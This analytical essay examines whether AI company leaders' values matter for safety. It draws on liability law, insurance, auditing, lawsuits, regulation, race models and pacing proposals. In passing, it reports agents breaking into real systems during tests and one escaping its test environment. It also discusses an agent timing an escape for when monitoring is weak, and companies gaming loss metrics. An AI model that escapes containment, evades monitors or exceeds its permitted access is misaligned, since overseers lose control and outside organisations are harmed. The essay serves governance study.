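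The NIST framework may matter most in court, even though companies cannot be certified against it. American judges and juries have tended to look to NIST's guidance on computer security, and Trout and colleagues expect them to do the same for AI. Following a standard would not settle a negligence case, because courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. If a $10,000 filter would have removed a 1-in-100 chance of a $5 million loss, it would have prevented an expected loss of $50,000, and a company that did without it could be negligent even if it was certified to some other standard.

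### Auditors inside the companies

In January 2026, outside testers still depended heavily on AI companies' goodwill. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers could substantially influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether it was published. They proposed four levels of assurance. At the first, which matched the best existing practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. Miles Brundage works for an institute that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that might carry them out.

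Access improved that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. It compared the six to the examiners bank regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

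OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay can do more damage than a redaction. If assessors find a serious fault in March and publish in June, a model that went on sale in April will already have millions of users.

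These assessors have less power than bank examiners, because a bank cannot send its examiners away. AI companies invited the assessors in, and the assessors' main power is to publish. Their reports could still indirectly increase the share of the harm that developers bear. Like the city in the Rochester case of 1899, a developer would have trouble persuading a jury that nobody could have foreseen an accident if its own assessors had warned it about the fault.

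The federal government has asked more companies to accept auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding" and says federal legislation could follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

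On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company must hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

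The companies will hire their own auditors, so an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. Underwriters Laboratories had the same conflict of interest, but it also had insurers who lost money when it approved a bad product. The accord could still make a difference at xAI, where the reviewers for the AI Safety Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It will probably change less at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already admitted outsiders.

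### Deaths and books

Lawsuits have put more pressure on chatbot companies than insurers have. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer took his own life. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, and the company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, and she held that Garcia could sue over defects in the app's design, as with any other product.

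Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death but introduced parental controls the following month. Both companies changed their products soon after families sued, though newspapers and legislators were also pressing them, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. No similar change has followed pressure from an insurer.

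The settlement came before any court had decided the main legal question, whether Character.AI was liable for a user's death. The company then announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, but in early December the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, subject to court approval. If injured users had $100 million in unpaid claims, they would receive less than a third of that, even if no other creditor were paid. A buyer in such a sale normally takes over the business without its old liabilities, and Character.AI says the service will keep running.

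Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had moved to Google in August 2024, in a deal that newspapers valued at about $2.7 billion. Most of the money was therefore beyond the reach of future victims before the first of these lawsuits began. Shavell's point about injurers who cannot pay applies much more to companies like this one than to OpenAI or Google.

Authors have done far better than bereaved families. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. If a copy would have cost $30, Anthropic paid a hundred times that price, so for this one kind of harm the developer's share may well be above 1. American copyright law makes such claims easy to value because it sets damages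 for each copied work and doesn't require the owner to prove a loss. There is no comparable scale for a death after months of conversation with a chatbot.

Small losses can go uncompensated because a lawsuit would cost more than the victim lost. A company that spends $50,000 investigating an AI agent's intrusion into its systems will not start a lawsuit that costs $200,000. A developer could cause thousands of such losses and pay for almost none of them, unless the victims could sue together or a regulator acted for them.

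On 12 November 2026, a group of non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They have a harder task than New York City did in 1889, because they must persuade a court that models nobody has built yet are dangerous enough to forbid.

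### Regulators and new laws

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not found that either company broke the law. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

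The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Vice President Vance said when it announced the accord. Most binding rules therefore come from the states and Europe. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It makes a company's published promises enforceable, but the company can still rewrite them, and the risk of a fine may encourage it to promise less.

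The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $1 million every 16 minutes. A second Californian law, on companion chatbots, may address ordinary harm more effectively. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and it lets injured users sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

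The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned as much in the second half of the year as in the first, its maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion. A fine that size is enough to affect a decision about safety, but a company that followed every rule would not be fined for any harm it still caused.

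A revised EU directive on product liability comes closer to making developers pay for the harm itself. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the European market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will not have to prove that the maker was careless, and if the maker refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Only individuals can claim, so a company would still have to sue under some other law if an AI agent broke into its systems.

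## Should leadership matter more for AI than it did for electricity?

Whether leadership should matter more for AI than it did for electricity depends on the kind of harm. The table compares electricity and AI on the features that determine how easily outsiders can make a company careful.

| Feature | Electricity, 1880–1920 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How often losses occur | Fires and deaths every year | Small losses often, no catastrophe so far |
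| How visible they are | A burned building or a body in the street | Often only in the company's own records |
| Largest plausible loss | A large building or a few city blocks | Possibly trillions of dollars or millions of lives |
| Leading firms | Three main equipment makers, but almost 2,000 American power stations by 1891 | Three companies supply over 80 per cent of the models that businesses pay for |
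| Speed of change | 16 years from the first insurers' rules to a national code | The length of task an agent can finish doubles about every four months |
| Who can inspect | Any city or insurance inspector | Mostly people the company lets in |
| Harm before sale | Mainly to the maker's own staff | Models broke into other organisations' systems during tests |

A chatbot that invents a refund rule is similar to a badly fused circuit. Both failures are common, somebody usually notices them, and a court or an insurer can put a price on the damage. For harms like these, leaders' values should matter no more for AI than they did for electricity in the 1890s. The case for worrying more about AI leaders rests on rare, very large losses and on models that the public has never seen.

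### Hidden decisions and missing claims

In 1889 anyone on Chambers Street could see the tangle of wires that killed John Feeks, but nobody outside an AI company can see a model that it is still training. The company's leaders decide how long to test the model, whether to let it work on the company's own computers, and whether to stop when a test goes badly. They can make these decisions before any customer, insurer or court is involved. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on such choices, as well as on how societies govern AI.

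Insurers would struggle to correct a bad choice, because they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. A fire insurer with 10,000 buildings, each with a 1-in-200 chance of an electrical fire, would see about 50 fires a year and would soon know whether a new fuse helped. If AI had a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, ten years without one would still be 90 per cent likely. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, ten years without one would be 99 per cent likely. After ten such years, an insurer would have very little evidence about which figure was right.

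A catastrophe could also cost far more than any company owns. The internalised share f would then be close to zero, which is where a leader's conscience has the most influence in the earlier model. Leaders do have a selfish reason to avoid a disaster that might kill them, as the du Ponts did when they lived beside their powder mills, but that reason covers only a few of the perhaps millions of lives at risk.

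Competition may also favour the wrong leaders. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) warns that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of disaster, five leaders honestly estimate it at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent, and each would go ahead only below 2 per cent. The project still happens because the leader with the lowest estimate goes ahead, even though the other four hold back and the five estimates are right on average.

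### A race with five teams

The same example can also be used to argue against the idea that leaders matter, because four good ones out of five did not help. Leaders also face pressure from investors who want growth and governments that want their country to stay ahead. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money".

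*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race could make everyone careless. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

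A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e = 0, it does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

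se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

Take five teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5. If all of them start at s = 0.8, a team that cuts s by 0.01 gains 0.004 and loses 0.002, so it cuts, and the others have the same reason to. They stop at s = 0.4, where the gain and the loss are both 0.002 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Every team would have been better off if they had all stayed at 0.8.

The table shows how the chance of disaster changes when the assumptions are varied one at a time, using the formulas for the three cases Armstrong and his co-authors analysed.

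| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Three teams instead of five | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Enmity of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 20% | 58% | 45% |
| Capability counts twice as much (μ = 2) | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The model gives every team the same enmity. Suppose instead that four teams keep safety at s = 0.4 while the fifth team's leader cares only about avoiding a disaster. If this leader takes every precaution, the team wins about one race in 500, and the chance of disaster falls only from 60 to 59.9 per cent. The leader can do slightly better by cutting safety to about 0.57. The team then wins 8 per cent of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to 58.7 per cent. Safety-minded founders give roughly this argument for competing, but the benefit in this example is small.

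The benefit is larger if the other four teams notice and adjust. They then face a weaker competitor, so they can take more precautions, and the chance of disaster falls to about 50 per cent. Halving every team's enmity toward the others reduces the risk much more, so a leader who could reconcile the teams would improve safety more than one who was only careful.

The model leaves out nearly everything that made electricity safer, including insurers, courts, inspectors and customers who prefer a safe product. It also assumes that the race has a single finishing line and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, however, several companies' AI models broke into real systems during tests. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller version could let enmity differ between teams and let the teams adjust gradually.

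OpenAI's leaders say they paused training and testing of their most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI probably had legal and political reasons to pause as well, but competition evidently leaves leaders some choice about whether to slow down.

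### Is nuclear power a better comparison?

Early electricity is a poor guide to disasters that nobody has seen. Nuclear power resembles advanced AI more closely in this respect, because serious accidents are rare and could bankrupt the company responsible. Trout, who later joined the AI insurer AIUC, argues that the nuclear industry managed this risk successfully and that AI developers should have similar rules.

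American law makes a nuclear plant's operator pay for an accident even if the operator wasn't careless. Victims cannot make the plant's suppliers pay instead, and the law caps total liability. Operators must buy insurance. No insurer could cover a plant alone, so insurers pool their money, and the government backs coverage for the worst losses.

The pool has too few accidents to set prices from past claims, so its engineers work out how an accident would happen. For example, if a cooling pump has a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year, its backup fails one time in 50, and the operators fail to correct the problem one time in 10, the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 50,000. An inspector who finds a neglected backup pump can recommend a higher premium without waiting for an accident.

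An insurer could attempt a similar calculation for AI by multiplying the chances that an agent tries to escape, that the barriers fail and that the monitors miss it. Unlike a pump, a capable agent might wait until monitoring was weak before trying to escape, and multiplying the three figures would then make the company look much safer than it was.

Compulsory insurance could still change a leader's decisions. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. If a company had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion loss, a fair premium would be $200 million. Halving the risk would save the company $100 million a year, enough to pay for a good deal of safety work even if the chief executive did not care about safety.

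The nuclear industry also found a way to discipline its own leaders. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, and a mutual insurer requires the utilities it covers to belong to INPO. When one utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO's members knew that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and that the regulator would step in if they failed. No outside assessor at an AI company has shown power comparable to INPO's.

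"Successful" may be too strong a word for the insurance, though, because it has rarely been tested. Insurers paid only about $70 million after Three Mile Island. The American system has about $16 billion available for a single accident, while the Fukushima disaster in Japan cost roughly $200 billion. A regulator also licenses each nuclear plant before it opens and can shut it down, so it is hard to say how much of the safety is due to the insurers.

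Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is easier to hide, and changes faster than nuclear technology. Hatz replies that a dissimilar precedent can still be useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, but it supports using the nuclear case to find ideas and problems, not to predict that the same rules would work.

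One case in the review that bears directly on character is that of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw the atomic bomb in the 1930s and tried to persuade other scientists to keep their fission research secret. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace that found his success was limited or ambiguous at best. Szilárd had unusual foresight and took the danger seriously, but he could not force his colleagues to comply, let alone other countries.

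### What if capable models are everywhere?

Capable AI models may be harder to contain than nuclear plants, which are few and stay in one place. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect such models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when somebody misuses one. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence.

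A ground-fault interrupter protects a person in a wet bathroom no matter who runs the power station. Similarly, a hospital with tested backups can recover from an AI-assisted attack no matter which company made the model. If most of society's protection came from measures like these, the values of five or six chief executives would matter much less.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, which would give institutions time to respond. They describe existing institutions as a source of stability, but one in need of serious reform. This develops the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay treats both electricity and AI as "normal" technologies, however transformative.

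The strength of their argument depends on how soon AI can do AI research by itself. In the first tests by Kapoor and his co-authors, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), nevertheless finds it plausible that today's base models could become superhuman AI researchers with more post-training. If this is right, a few companies could make very rapid progress internally before hospitals or legislatures had adapted to it. Leaders' choices would then matter a great deal, at least for a time.

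### Leaders who propose limits

In the race model, the best thing a leader could do was change the race, and several leaders are now offering to. Amodei called for slower progress in September, and Altman and Musk both responded favourably. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Amodei proposed in his second essay, including outside evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

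On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

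They suggested measuring perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one-quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probability is one-half, its perplexity is 2, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

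Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to his figures, which appear in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

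Kaplan also warned that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one. Its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to its recent incidents. Kaplan also wants companies to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise thinks monitoring and AI's share of research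 deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

Larsen and his co-authors would still welcome a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party enforced it. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. If those methods made training three times as efficient during a one-year limit, a company could make up much of the lost progress soon after the limit ended. They think the delay would probably be worthwhile anyway.

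### Sincere, or bad for rivals?

Edison wanted a legal cap on voltage that his own system already met. A founder who proposes a limit on AI may also be trying to hold back competitors. Karpf notes that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

Whether proposing a limit is a sacrifice depends on whom the limit would stop. Suppose three companies have models with losses of 1.50, 1.55 and 1.60. A limit of 1.50 would stop the leader immediately and let the others catch up, so the leader would be sacrificing its lead by proposing it. But if the leader had secretly trained a model with a loss of 1.40, and the agreement exempted existing models, the same limit would protect its lead. Until Altman and Brockman name a number and explain how it would apply to unreleased models, nobody can tell which kind of limit they are proposing.

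Rivals will notice if a proposal for restraint favors whoever makes it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance, according to one of the studies in Hatz's review. That Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's call suggests they did not expect it to hurt them more than him. Their welcome is less reassuring for smaller developers outside the group, who could find that a few large companies had agreed on rules that only large companies could afford.

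Another check is what the proposer gives up before anyone else agrees. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). That is a modest sacrifice, and Anthropic made a similar one through Kaplan's reply. In the race model, such openness alone raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 67 per cent when all five teams learn one another's capabilities. If the openness then helps them reach an agreement that halves their enmity, the chance falls to 45 per cent.

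Private records would be the best evidence, as they were for Edison. His letter about copying Westinghouse's equipment contradicted what he told the public. Historians had to wait decades for such letters, but evaluators with access to an AI company's internal messages could now compare those messages with its public position.

A proposer's motives do not determine whether a rule is good. Edison's call for public inspectors served his interests, but it was sensible. His proposed ban on alternating current was a mistake, though he seems to have believed in it. Governments could likewise judge the AI companies' proposals on their merits, adopting the limits and outside checks but refusing any exemption for models the proposers have already built.
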